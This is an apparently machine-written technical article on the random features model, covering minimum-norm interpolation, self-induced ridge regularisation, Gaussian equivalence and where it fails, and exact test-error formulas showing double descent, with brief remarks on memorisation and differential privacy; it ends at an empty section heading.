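# The random features model as a way to analyse generalisation and privacy in overparameterised learning

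## The model and the questions it is used to answer

The random features (RF) model is a neural network with two layers. The weights in the first layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only those in the second. The model was introduced in 2007 to speed up an older family of learning methods. Theorists now use it mostly because they can calculate how it behaves after training, however many parameters it has. They want to know how well a very large model predicts on new data and how much it reveals about its training data.

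### Networks that fit everything

Neural networks can generalise well with more parameters than data points, although textbook statistics warns against such models because they can fit the noise in their training set along with the pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One network, with 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per photograph, correctly labelled all the training images and 89% of the test images. When they trained the same network on random labels, it again reached 100% on the training images but only about 10% on the test images, the accuracy expected from guessing.

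The perfect fit to random labels is awkward for classical guarantees, which work by limiting the set of functions that a learning method can return. A method that can fit random labels perfectly has no useful limit of this kind. The usual devices for restraining a network did not explain the good test score either, since the network still reached about 86% with data augmentation and weight decay switched off. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give a short argument that better bounds of the old type will not help. Suppose even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new cases because the labels are noisy. A model that fits its training data perfectly has training error zero and true error at least q, so the gap between them, and therefore any valid bound on that gap, is at least q however much data there is.

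A perfect fit to random labels also means that the parameters hold information about individual examples, since random labels contain no general rule to learn. Large language models retain text more literally. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. Given the start of a passage, the model reproduced the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data. The rate was roughly a quarter of that for comparable passages outside the training data, so some of the matches occurred because the text was predictable, and the rest are evidence of memorisation.

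Nobody has a formula for the parameters that a large trained network ends up with. For the RF model there is one.

### Definition and two readings

Let an input x consist of d numbers. The model computes

f(x) = φ(Vx)ᵀθ

from the inside out. V is a matrix of random numbers with p rows and d columns, so Vx is a list of p random weighted sums of the input. The activation function φ acts on each sum separately: ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers by zero, and tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The p numbers that result are the features of x. The output is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ, and only θ is trained. For one sample with label y the loss is quadratic, (f(x) − y)², and training minimises its average over n samples. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, draw the entries of V from a Gaussian distribution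 with variance 1/d and scale each input to length √d, which keeps the entries of Vx at an ordinary size whatever d is.

The random features model can be viewed as a fully connected two-layer network whose hidden weights stay fixed at their random initial values. It therefore does not learn features, whereas an ordinary network changes its internal representation during training.

The other reading, which is the original one, comes from kernel methods. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and every training input, where the weights are fitted. This works well on small datasets but needs a table of similarities between every pair of training samples. Rahimi and Recht (2007) avoided the table in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. For the Gaussian kernel, they draw a random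 direction ω and compute two features, cos ωᵀx and sin ωᵀx. Multiplying the features of x by those of x′ and adding the products gives cos ωᵀ(x − x′). The average of this over all ω is exactly the kernel, so an average over finitely many random directions approximates it. By their bound, about 1,060 directions keep the error for a given pair of inputs below 0.1 with 99% probability.

On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, an exact kernel machine took 44 hours to reach 2.2% error. Fitting a linear model to features built from random grids took 25 minutes to reach the same error, although the cosine features did much worse (11.6%). Rahimi and Recht wanted far fewer features than samples because their aim was to save computation. Later theoretical work mostly concerns the opposite case, where the number of features p is larger than the number of samples n. As p grows without limit, the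 RF model becomes the kernel method it approximates, so varying p gives models ranging from a tiny network to a kernel machine.

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, who computed the model's test error exactly in a large-size limit, mention both readings. Their letters differ from the ones used here, and N is a particular trap:

| Quantity | Here | Mei and Montanari | Rahimi and Recht |
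|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | d | d | d |
| Training samples | n | n | N |
| Features | p | N | D random directions |
| Frozen first-layer weights | V | Θ | ω |
| Trained weights | θ | a | w |

Other papers write k for the number of features. A model with p greater than n is overparameterised.

### The solution that training reaches

The features of the n training inputs form the rows of an n × p matrix Φ, and the labels form a vector Y. The parameters θ fit the training data perfectly when Φθ = Y. If p > n, this system has more unknowns than equations, so if it has a solution it has infinitely many, all with zero training loss. We can determine which one training returns by following the path θ takes during training.

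The gradient of the average loss is (2/n)Φᵀ(Φθ − Y). Multiplying by Φᵀ produces a weighted sum of the rows of Φ, so every step of gradient descent moves θ along the feature vectors of the training samples and in no other direction. Starting from θ = 0, the parameters always have the form Φᵀα for some list α of n numbers. Put this into Φθ = Y and the condition becomes ΦΦᵀα = Y. The matrix K = ΦΦᵀ has only n rows and n columns, and it is invertible when the training feature vectors are linearly independent. Then exactly one α works, and

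θ* = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y = Φ⁺Y,

where Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the usual extension of the matrix inverse to matrices that are not square.

This θ* is also the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest parameter vector that fits the data exactly. Any other exact fit is θ* + z with Φz = 0. Such a z is perpendicular to every row of Φ and hence to θ*, so by Pythagoras the squared length of θ* + z is that of θ* plus that of z. Zhao (2026) gives this proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* and points out that it identifies the limit only if training converges to an exact fit, and that convergence needs a separate argument.

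Let r = Φθ − Y be the vector of training errors. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a smooth flow, and because the loss is quadratic, r obeys the linear equation dr/dt = −(2/n)Kr. The solution is a sum of exponentials that all decay to zero when K is invertible, so the flow reaches θ*. Ordinary gradient descent also reaches θ* if its steps are small enough. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) notes that when gradient descent starts from a point other than zero, it ends at the exact fit nearest to that point.

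#### Two samples and three features

Take d = 2, n = 2, p = 3 and ReLU. Suppose the random draw gave V the rows (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), rounded here to keep the sums easy. The first training input is (1, 0) with label 3, and the second is (0, 1) with label 0. Multiplying by V and setting negative entries to zero gives them the features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). An exact fit must satisfy

θ₁ + θ₃ = 3 and θ₂ + θ₃ = 0.

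The solutions are (2 + t, −1 + t, 1 − t) for any number t, and their squared length is 6 + 3t². The shortest has t = 0, so θ* = (2, −1, 1). The vectors (3, 0, 0) and (0, −3, 3) fit the two samples just as well, with squared lengths 9 and 18.

The three fits disagree on new inputs. For example, the input (1, 1) has features (0, 0, 2), and the fits predict 2, 0 and 6. Test error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value over new inputs. If the true value at (1, 1) is 3, the shortest fit has a squared error of 1 there and the other two have 9. If the true value is 6, the longest fit has an error of 0.

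So a small norm does not by itself guarantee good prediction. Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise much of the literature for calling low norm "simplicity" and relying on the appeal of that word instead of a theorem connecting norm to prediction. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a larger norm can accompany better prediction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%. The comparison is loose because the two norms belong to different sets of features, but it makes it hard to see a small norm as the cause of good prediction. In the RF model, θ* has a formula, so one can compute its test error directly for a given activation, data distribution and size, without assuming beforehand that low-norm solutions are good.

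The minimum-norm rule, that gradient descent finds the shortest solution, also depends on training θ directly. Zhao illustrates this with the equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Gradient descent on x from zero ends at (1/5, 2/5), the shortest solution. If each coordinate is instead the square of a trained number, and training starts very close to zero, gradient descent ends near (0, 1/2), the non-negative solution with the smallest sum. The loss as a function of x is the same in both cases. A fully trained network multiplies the weights of its layers together, so we have no reason to expect the minimum-norm rule to carry over unchanged.

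### Why linear regression and other losses will not do

Linear regression, f(x) = xᵀθ, is simpler than the RF model and also has a closed-form solution, but it has one parameter per input coordinate, so p = d. In the example above, it would have two weights and two samples, so there would be only one exact fit, (3, 0), and no choice between fits to study. Adding a third weight would require adding a third coordinate to every input, which changes the data and perhaps the difficulty of the task. In the RF model, one can add a weight by adding a row to V, without changing the data.

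Mei and Montanari list further ways in which linear regression with Gaussian inputs differs from what is observed in larger models. Its test error is lowest with fewer parameters than samples, unless one assumes a special mismatch between the model and the true function. Some explicit regularisation of θ always gives lower test error than none. Its output is also linear in the input, unlike that of practical neural networks. The RF model is nonlinear in the input x but still linear in θ, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

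The quadratic loss matters as much as the frozen layer, because it lets us write down the state of training at any moment. In the example, K has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the training errors are combinations of e⁻³ᵗ and e⁻ᵗ. The two predictions are about 2.37 and 0.48 at time t = 1, and about 2.99 and 0.01 at t = 5, close to the labels 3 and 0. The trained prediction at a new input, φ(Vx)ᵀΦ⁺Y, is also linear in the labels, so changing one label changes the prediction by that amount times one entry of φ(Vx)ᵀΦ⁺. The logistic loss, common in classification, has neither property. When some θ separates the classes perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite θ, and the weights grow for ever, roughly like the logarithm of training time, while their direction converges.

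### Terms for fit and for privacy

A ridge penalty is a multiple of the squared length of θ added to the training loss. It makes long parameter vectors expensive, and the fit is then no longer exact. Minimising ‖Φθ − Y‖² + λ‖θ‖² gives

θ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y,

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 1 the example yields θ = (1.125, −0.375, 0.75), which predicts 1.875 and 0.375 on the training samples where the labels are 3 and 0. With λ = 0.01 it yields (1.983, −0.987, 0.997), already close to θ*, and as λ shrinks to zero the ridge solution becomes θ*. Papers scale λ in different ways. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a positive λ.

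The interpolation threshold is the size at which the model can first fit the labels exactly. In this model it lies at p = n, where there are as many unknowns as equations. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, trained RF models of increasing size to tell 50 photographs of frogs from 50 of trucks. The training error vanished once p passed 100, the total number of photographs, although each photograph has d = 3,072 numbers. The threshold therefore depends on the number of samples rather than the input dimension. Test error tends to peak at the threshold and then fall again as p grows, a pattern known as double descent.

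An exact fit can also expose a model to membership inference, which means deciding from the model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. For example, a clinic might train a model on its patients' records and let outsiders query it. An outsider who holds someone's record can enter it and compare the prediction with the known outcome. If the match is suspiciously good, the person was probably a patient. In the small example above, the model returns exactly 3 for the training input (1, 0), but misses by 1 at the unseen input (1, 1) if the true value there is 3. Larger models are more exposed in some settings but not in others. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) proved in *Parameters or Privacy* that vulnerability rises with the number of parameters in a linear regression on Gaussian data. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022)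 reports cases in which a larger model with suitable regularisation protects its data better than a smaller one that predicts equally well.

Resisting one attack says little about the next, so privacy researchers prefer a guarantee that covers all of them. Call two datasets adjacent if they differ in one sample. A randomised training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible parameters,

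P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Let S be the set of trained models that would lead an insurer to refuse someone cover, and suppose that training without this person's record produces such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and negligible δ, including the record can raise this to at most 2.7%. With ε = 4 the limit is 55%, and with ε = 8 it exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain the probability of this event. Bombari and Mondelli give 1, 2, 4 and 8 as typical choices of ε in practice, with δ below 1/n. It needs to be this small because an algorithm that published one training record at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

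The minimum-norm interpolator fails this test. Changing the label 3 in the example to 2 moves θ* from (2, −1, 1) to (4/3, −2/3, 2/3). For anyone who knows V, the first vector has probability one under the original data and zero under the altered data, so the inequality fails for every ε and every δ below one. A private algorithm has to add randomness that hides such shifts. Differentially private gradient descent (DP-GD) does this by adding noise to its steps.

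## Replacing the nonlinear features by simpler ones

The matrix Φ in the formula θ* = Φ⁺Y is hard to analyse. It is formed by multiplying two random matrices and then applying φ to every entry of the product, and the standard results about random matrices do not cover that last step. Most analyses therefore begin by replacing φ(Vx) with simpler features that lead to the same errors. In the proportional regime, where d, n and p grow together at fixed ratios, each simpler feature can be the sum of a constant, a linear function of x and random noise.

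### Splitting the activation into parts

Each number that enters the activation is a weighted sum vᵀx, where v is a row of V. For an input of length √d and a row of Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, this sum is a standard Gaussian number G. So only the behaviour of φ on Gaussian input matters, and the Hermite polynomials describe it conveniently:

He₀(u) = 1, He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = (u² − 1)/√2, He₃(u) = (u³ − 3u)/√6, …

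On Gaussian input, each of them has a mean square of one, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. One can therefore write φ as μ₀He₀ + μ₁He₁ + μ₂He₂ + …, where the coefficient μₖ is the average of φ(G)Heₖ(G). The cross terms vanish, so the mean square of φ(G), which is its power, equals μ₀² + μ₁² + μ₂² + …. Everything beyond the linear part has total power

μ⋆² = E[φ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

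For ReLU, μ₀ is the average of max(G, 0), which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The coefficient μ₁ is the average of G·max(G, 0), which is 1/2. The power of ReLU is also 1/2, because max(G, 0)² equals G·max(G, 0). That leaves μ⋆² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091, so μ⋆ ≈ 0.301.

| Part of ReLU | Coefficient | Share of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.399 | 32% |
| Linear | 0.5 | 50% |
| Quadratic | 0.282 | 16% |
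| Cubic | 0 | 0% |
| All higher parts | – | 2% |

The activation tanh is closer to linear, with μ₀ = 0, μ₁ ≈ 0.606 and μ⋆² ≈ 0.027. Some papers write μ₂ instead of μ⋆.

### Why the curved part acts like noise

If G and G′ are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, then

E[φ(G)φ(G′)] = μ₀² + μ₁²ρ + μ₂²ρ² + μ₃²ρ³ + ….

For a Gaussian input x, the weighted sums of two features with rows v and v′ have a correlation ρ close to vᵀv′. Two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, so ρ is typically about 1/√d in size. With d = 10,000, the linear parts of the two features therefore have a correlation of about ρ = 0.01, and the curved parts have a correlation of at most about ρ² = 0.0001.

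Weak correlations can still add up over thousands of features. A p × p matrix of random entries of size s can stretch a vector by a factor of order s√p. For the linear parts, s is 1/√d and the factor is √(p/d), which stays constant as both sizes grow. For the quadratic parts, s is 1/d and the factor √p/d goes to zero. (The squares ρ² are all positive and share an average of 1/d, but this moves all the features together and merges with the constant.) Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, go through this calculation for every power. In the proportional regime, the features end up with the same covariance as

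μ₀**1** + μ₁Vx + μ⋆z,

where **1** is a vector of ones and z holds p independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh for each sample.

Given V, the curved part is a deterministic function of x. But when the number of samples is only proportional to d, there is too little data to find the pattern in it. For the same reason, the model in this regime learns only the linear part of the true function, and Mei and Montanari found that its nonlinear part behaves like extra label noise.

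### A penalty that nobody imposed

The correlation formula works equally well for two samples and one random row. This gives the kernel matrix K = ΦΦᵀ of a very wide model, with p much larger than n and d. Entry (i, j) of K/p is the average of φ(vᵀxᵢ)φ(vᵀxⱼ) over the p rows, which for large p is close to its expectation, with ρ = xᵢᵀxⱼ/d. Two different samples have ρ of about 1/√d, so only the constant and linear terms count. A sample paired with itself has ρ = 1, and every term counts in full. If X is the n × d matrix of training inputs, then

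K/p ≈ μ₀²**11**ᵀ + μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I.

Exact values for ReLU show how good the approximation is. At ρ = 0.1 the expectation is 0.1850, and the constant and linear terms give 0.1842. At ρ = 1 the expectation is 0.5, but these terms give only 0.409. The difference of 0.091 is μ⋆², which the approximation adds on the diagonal.

To see what this does to predictions, subtract μ₀ from the activation so that the constant disappears. The trained model predicts φ(Vx)ᵀΦ⁺Y. A typical new input is nearly perpendicular to every training input, so its similarities to them, divided by p, are just μ₁²Xx/d, with no extra term. Putting these together and cancelling μ₁² gives

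f(x) ≈ (Xx/d)ᵀ (XXᵀ/d + (μ⋆²/μ₁²) I)⁻¹ Y.

This is ridge regression on the raw inputs, rescaled to length one, with penalty μ⋆²/μ₁², which is about 0.363 for ReLU and 0.075 for tanh. If the constant term is kept, the regression gains an intercept, which is hardly penalised when n is large. Mei and Montanari call the effect "self-induced" regularisation. They argue informally from the diagonal of K/p that the penalty should be of the order of the variance of φ(G), which is 0.341 for ReLU. But 0.25 of this is the diagonal of μ₁²XXᵀ/d, so only μ⋆² = 0.091 is left to act as a penalty.

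The model has zero training error but predicts like a ridge regression, whose fit is not exact, because it is a linear fit with a narrow spike at each training point. Suppose the training inputs are all perpendicular to one another and one of them has label 3. Its diagonal entry in the kernel matrix is 0.25 + 0.091 = 0.341, so the linear part of the model contributes 3 × 0.25/0.341, or about 2.2, at that input. The curved part contributes the other 0.8. At a new input with ρ = 0.5 to the training input, the curved part contributes less than 0.2, and at a typical new input it contributes almost nothing.

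An explicit ridge penalty λ on θ adds λ/p to the diagonal of K/p, so the total penalty becomes (μ⋆² + λ/p)/μ₁². Tuning λ can therefore only raise the total above 0.363. Mei and Montanari proved that in very wide models the best λ is zero once the signal is strong enough compared with the noise, so the built-in penalty is then already at least as large as it should be.

At moderate widths the built-in penalty is uneven. The noise vectors z of the n samples form an n × p matrix Z, and the penalty term is μ⋆²ZZᵀ/p instead of μ⋆²I. The eigenvalues of ZZᵀ/p lie roughly between (1 − √(n/p))² and (1 + √(n/p))², which is 0.81 to 1.21 when p = 100n and 0.25 to 2.25 when p = 4n. At p = n the lower end reaches zero, so some directions have almost no protection from noise, and the test error peaks at this width.

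### What Gaussian equivalence claims, and the proofs

Gaussian equivalence is the claim that training on the surrogate features μ₀**1** + μ₁Vx + μ⋆z gives the same limiting training and test errors as training on φ(Vx). The claim concerns only the errors, and individual features do not become Gaussian. For example, a ReLU feature is exactly zero for half of all inputs, while a Gaussian feature is almost never exactly zero. The model's output does become Gaussian, because it sums many features and none of them dominates.

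Mei and Montanari established the equivalence for ridge regression by computing both errors and getting the same formula. They also simulated the Gaussian surrogate with d = 100 and n = 300, using the ReLU values of μ₁ and μ⋆, and the results matched the curve computed for actual ReLU features. Their theorem requires a fixed positive λ. They reach the interpolator by letting λ shrink to zero after taking the sizes to infinity, and they conjecture that the order of these two limits makes no difference.

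Their method depends on having a formula for θ, so it does not extend to losses without one. For those losses, one has to show directly that the output is Gaussian. This is easier for weights chosen in advance than for trained ones, which depend on the features they multiply. In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) proved that the output and the target are approximately jointly Gaussian under certain conditions on the activation and the weight matrices. They conjectured that the same holds for trained weights and for inputs from deep image generators. In their experiments with generators trained on CIFAR photographs, the measured test errors matched the Gaussian predictions.

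Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, then proved the equivalence for trained weights and a broad class of convex losses. They replace the features of one training sample at a time with Gaussian ones and bound how much each replacement changes the minimum training loss. To do so, they compare the trained weights with those obtained when that sample is left out. The weights trained without the sample are independent of it, so a central limit theorem applies to them. The sum of the n changes vanishes as p grows, at a rate close to 1/√p. For the test error, they add two small terms to the training loss and calculate the error from how the minimum changes.

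Their proof covers only odd activations, such as tanh, so it excludes ReLU. For ReLU they rely on simulations, in which the errors with real and surrogate features, averaged over 100 trials, were already very close at d = 200 and n = 600. Mei and Montanari's theorem for ridge regression does include ReLU, so this gap in their proof matters only for other losses.

Montanari and Saeed (2022) extended the equivalence to more general losses and to other kinds of features. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that this result assumes the trained weights lie in a set of directions along which the data look Gaussian. If training aligns the weights with a direction along which the data do not look Gaussian, the proof no longer applies and the equivalence can fail.

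### Where the replacement gives wrong answers

The simplest failures involve no random features. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) studies linear classifiers on data from two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each sample is a linear combination of p directions whose coefficients are independent factors, and only a few of these factors depend on the class. Those few each equal ys + e, where s is the signal and e is noise with variance one. With s = √2 and Gaussian e, the sign of the factor gives the wrong class 7.9% of the time. If e is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the same s puts the factor above 0.41 for one class and below −0.41 for the other, so its sign is never wrong. The means and variances are the same in both cases, so a surrogate that matches only those is identical for both.

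Here the Gaussian surrogate gets the classification error wrong. Mai and Liao proved that the surrogate reproduces the training and test performance only if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian, while the noise in the other factors can have any shape. In their histograms of the classifier's outputs at n = 600 and p = 200, the outputs within each class remain Gaussian when the noise is uniform in the 199 uninformative factors, but not when it is uniform in the single informative factor. In the limit, squared loss produces the same classifier from the real data as from the Gaussian surrogate, so it cannot take advantage of a favourable noise shape. With ±1 noise, n = 800 and p = 200, logistic loss classified better than squared loss with its best ridge penalty, but it did not do so on the matching Gaussian data.

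In the RF model, the surrogate can also fail for Gaussian inputs if the model is large enough. The quadratic parts of the features dropped out above because √p/d went to zero. When n and p grow like d², this ratio no longer vanishes, and the surrogate has to include the quadratic parts. Wen and colleagues showed that the obvious extension, replacing all the products xᵢxⱼ and the centred squares xᵢ² − 1 by independent Gaussian numbers, fails when the labels depend on a few directions of the input, for example on uᵀx for a unit vector u. Training then puts substantial weight on (uᵀx)² − 1, which is a shifted chi-squared variable and does not average out to a Gaussian. The surrogate therefore gives the wrong output distribution, and also the wrong errors if either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

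Their simulation uses d = 50, n = 1,250 and ReLU features to compare two kinds of labels. One is a polynomial in uᵀx, and the other spreads quadratic and cubic terms of the same size randomly over all directions. The Gaussian surrogate predicts identical errors for both, so any gap between the two measured curves is evidence against it. There is no gap when the training and test losses are both quadratic. When training uses the hinge loss (a standard loss for classification), or testing counts misclassifications, the errors for the randomly spread labels still match the prediction, but those for the single-direction labels do not. A histogram of the outputs from a run with a quadratic activation shows the cause. The outputs are close to a bell curve for the random labels but not for the single-direction ones.

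Wen and colleagues repair the surrogate by leaving the few important directions unchanged. They keep uᵀx and (uᵀx)² − 1 and replace only the rest by Gaussian numbers. If the labels depend on s directions, this adds s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian features to an otherwise Gaussian model, which can still be solved. The repaired surrogate also correctly predicts how wide a model must be to classify all its training samples without error, which the purely Gaussian surrogate gets wrong. The proof covers fewer cases than the simulations. It requires a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as d grows, and a ridge penalty that does not vanish too fast, so it does not cover exact interpolation.

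Yaakoubi and colleagues give a criterion that accounts for both kinds of failure. Let m be the average of the trained weights over many possible training sets. For a new sample with feature vector x, the output behaves like xᵀm plus independent Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian exactly when xᵀm is. In Mai and Liao's data, m is partly aligned with the informative factors, and in the quadratic case with (uᵀx)² − 1. The criterion is not fully proved, because it relies on a conjectured extension of a comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices and on the assumption that the trained weights are approximately Gaussian.

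The Gaussian surrogate can predict the test error correctly even when the outputs are not Gaussian. One of their simulations uses 50 samples with 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution, and labels that are linear in the features plus noise. The training loss shifts gradually from squared to absolute error. With purely squared loss, the surrogate gives the right test error even though the histogram of outputs is plainly not Gaussian, because the average squared error of a linear model on linear labels depends only on means and covariances, which the surrogate matches by construction. Once the loss includes some absolute error, the prediction is off. On MNIST digits, the outputs for the two classes are also not Gaussian, and the classification performance predicted from a Gaussian fit does not match the measured performance.

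For the RF model with squared loss, the surrogate is well justified for test error but less so for privacy. The success of a membership inference attack depends on the whole distribution of outputs, so a surrogate can give the right mean squared error but the wrong success rate for the attack.

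## Computing the test error as the model grows

In the proportional regime, the test error of the RF model has an exact formula. Without a ridge penalty, the formula is short enough to evaluate by hand and shows how the error depends on the number of features, the amount of data, the label noise and the activation. The formula reproduces double descent and shows that a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak.

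### The theorem

Mei and Montanari draw the inputs uniformly from the sphere of radius √d and the rows of V uniformly from the sphere of radius one. This is nearly the same as drawing them from a Gaussian distribution, because a Gaussian vector with many entries has an almost constant length. The true function has three parts:

f⋆(x) = β₀ + βᵀx + g(x).

The linear part has power F₁², its mean square over inputs, which equals the squared length of β. The function g is random, with power F⋆², no constant or linear part, and no preferred direction. Each training label is f⋆(x) plus independent noise of variance τ². The test error compares predictions with f⋆(x), so it excludes noise in the labels of new inputs.

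Suppose d, n and p grow at fixed ratios, with a fixed ridge penalty λ > 0. The theorem then gives the limiting test error as

F₁²B + (τ² + F⋆²)V + F⋆².

The functions B and V depend on n/d, p/d, the penalty and the activation, but not on the target or the noise. The constant β₀ does not affect the limit. The power F⋆² appears twice because the model learns none of g, and g also acts as extra label noise during training.

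When the target is linear, F₁²B is the bias and τ²V is the variance, both defined over repeated draws of the label noise with V and the training inputs fixed. The bias is the squared error of the average prediction, and the variance is the mean squared deviation of the predictions from that average. A model with almost no features makes nearly constant predictions, so B = 1 and V = 0.

### The random-matrix calculation

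The prediction is linear in the labels, so the squared error is quadratic in them. By symmetry, the direction of β makes no difference, so one may average over it as well as over the noise. The average leaves three traces, which are sums of the diagonal entries of matrix products:

B = 1 − 2Ψ₁ + Ψ₂ and V = Ψ₃.

Ψ₁ measures how closely the prediction agrees with the linear target, Ψ₂ measures the power of the prediction that comes from the signal, and Ψ₃ measures the power that comes from the noise. Each trace contains the inverse of ΦᵀΦ plus a multiple of the identity, multiplied by other matrices built from the same V and X, so the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ alone are not enough to compute it.

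Mei and Montanari get round this by differentiating a log-determinant. For an invertible symmetric matrix M, the derivative of log det(M + sQ) with respect to s, at s = 0, is the trace of M⁻¹Q. They build a matrix with p + n rows. Its off-diagonal blocks contain the features plus an adjustable multiple of their linear part, and its diagonal blocks contain adjustable multiples of VVᵀ, XXᵀ/d and the identity. Half the derivative of the log-determinant with respect to the off-diagonal coefficient gives Ψ₁, and second derivatives with respect to the diagonal coefficients give Ψ₂ and Ψ₃. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) had used a simpler matrix of this kind, which was enough to calculate the variance but not the bias.

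To find the log-determinant, they remove one feature or one sample at a time. A standard identity expresses a diagonal entry of the inverse matrix through the column just removed and the inverse of what remains. The removed column is not independent of the remaining matrix, because both contain the same inputs. They therefore split every vector into its component along the removed weight vector and the rest. The first component changes the remaining matrix only by a term of low rank, and the rest is independent of the removed column. In the limit this yields

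ν₁ = (p/d) / (−ξ − ν₂ − ζ²ν₂/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂))

and a second equation with ν₁ and ν₂ exchanged and n in place of p. Here ν₁ and ν₂ are rescaled traces of the two diagonal blocks of the inverse, ξ is an imaginary number that goes to zero with the ridge penalty, and ζ = μ₁/μ⋆. Integrating the solution over ξ gives the log-determinant, and differentiating that gives B and V.

The formulas are correct only with ζ = μ₁/μ⋆. The December 2020 version of the paper defines ζ this way in the main statement of the theorem, but as μ₁²/μ⋆² in the introductory one. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) repeats the squared definition beside the same formulas, while *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) uses the unsquared one. For a very wide ReLU model with n = 3d, the squared definition would give B = 0.005 instead of 0.028.

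### The formulas without a ridge penalty

As λ goes to zero, only the product χ = ν₁ν₂ matters, and it solves a quadratic equation. Mei and Montanari write B and V as ratios of long polynomials in χ. They become much shorter in terms of c = ζ²χ/(ζ²χ − 1), which is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(1 − c)(m − c) = (μ⋆²/μ₁²) c,

where m is the smaller of n/d and p/d. The number c is the share of the linear function that the model reproduces on average. If one averages the predictions over all draws of V, the training inputs and the noise, the result is c·βᵀx.

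With fewer features than samples, the polynomials reduce to

B = (1 − c) · n/(n − p) and V = p/(n − p).

The Gaussian surrogate features explain both expressions. In ordinary least squares with p Gaussian predictors, label noise of variance τ² adds about τ²p/(n − p) to the test error, which gives V. Even with unlimited data, p features can represent only a share c of the linear function's power. The missing share 1 − c adds directly to the test error and also acts as extra noise during training, so it contributes (1 − c)(1 + p/(n − p)) in total, which is B.

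With more features than samples,

B = (n/d)(1 − c)²/(n/d − c²) + (1 − c) · n/(p − n),

V = c²/(n/d − c²) + n/(p − n).

The first term in each line is the error of a model with unlimited width, which predicts like a ridge regression on the raw inputs. The second term is the extra error from finite width. For comparison, if the features were pure noise, the minimum-norm interpolator would have a test error of τ²n/(p − n) from label noise.

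These formulas depend on p only through n/(p − n), so above the threshold both bias and variance fall steadily as the number of features grows. In linear regression on Gaussian inputs, the bias instead rises beyond the threshold, because each new parameter also adds an input coordinate with an unknown coefficient.

### ReLU features with three samples per dimension

Take ReLU, n = 3d, no ridge penalty and a linear target with F₁² = 1. For ReLU, μ⋆²/μ₁² is 0.3634.

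A model with p = d has a third as many features as samples, and m = 1. The equation for c is (1 − c)² = 0.3634c, so c = 0.552. This gives B = 0.448 × 3/2 = 0.672 and V = 1/2.

For every p above n, m = 3 and c = 0.855. The formulas become

B = 0.028 + 0.145 · n/(p − n) and V = 0.322 + n/(p − n).

The test error is B without noise and B + 0.5V with noise of variance τ² = 0.5. The last column of the table gives the error with the best ridge penalty for each width, calculated from the formulas for λ > 0.

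| p/n | B | V | Error with τ² = 0.5, no ridge | Error with τ² = 0.5, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.672 | 0.50 | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.173 | 1.32 | 0.834 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.66 | 0.404 | 0.257 |
| Unlimited | 0.028 | 0.32 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1. With this noise and no ridge, the best model below the threshold has p close to n/4 and an error of 0.90. The error is 6.1 just below the threshold, at p = 0.9n, and 6.6 just above it, at p = 1.1n. Any model with p above about 1.9n does better than every model with fewer features than samples. Without noise, the best model below the threshold has p close to n/2 and an error of 0.62, and a model above the threshold needs only about 1.25n features to beat it.

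The same formulas apply when p is fixed and the amount of data n varies, and more data can then increase the error. Suppose p = 3d and τ² = 0.5. The error is 0.98 at n = d, rises to 6.2 at n = 2.7d because n is close to p, and falls to 0.47 at n = 9d. As n grows further, the error approaches 1 − c = 0.145, the part of the linear function that 3d ReLU features cannot represent with any amount of data.

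### Why the bias peaks as well

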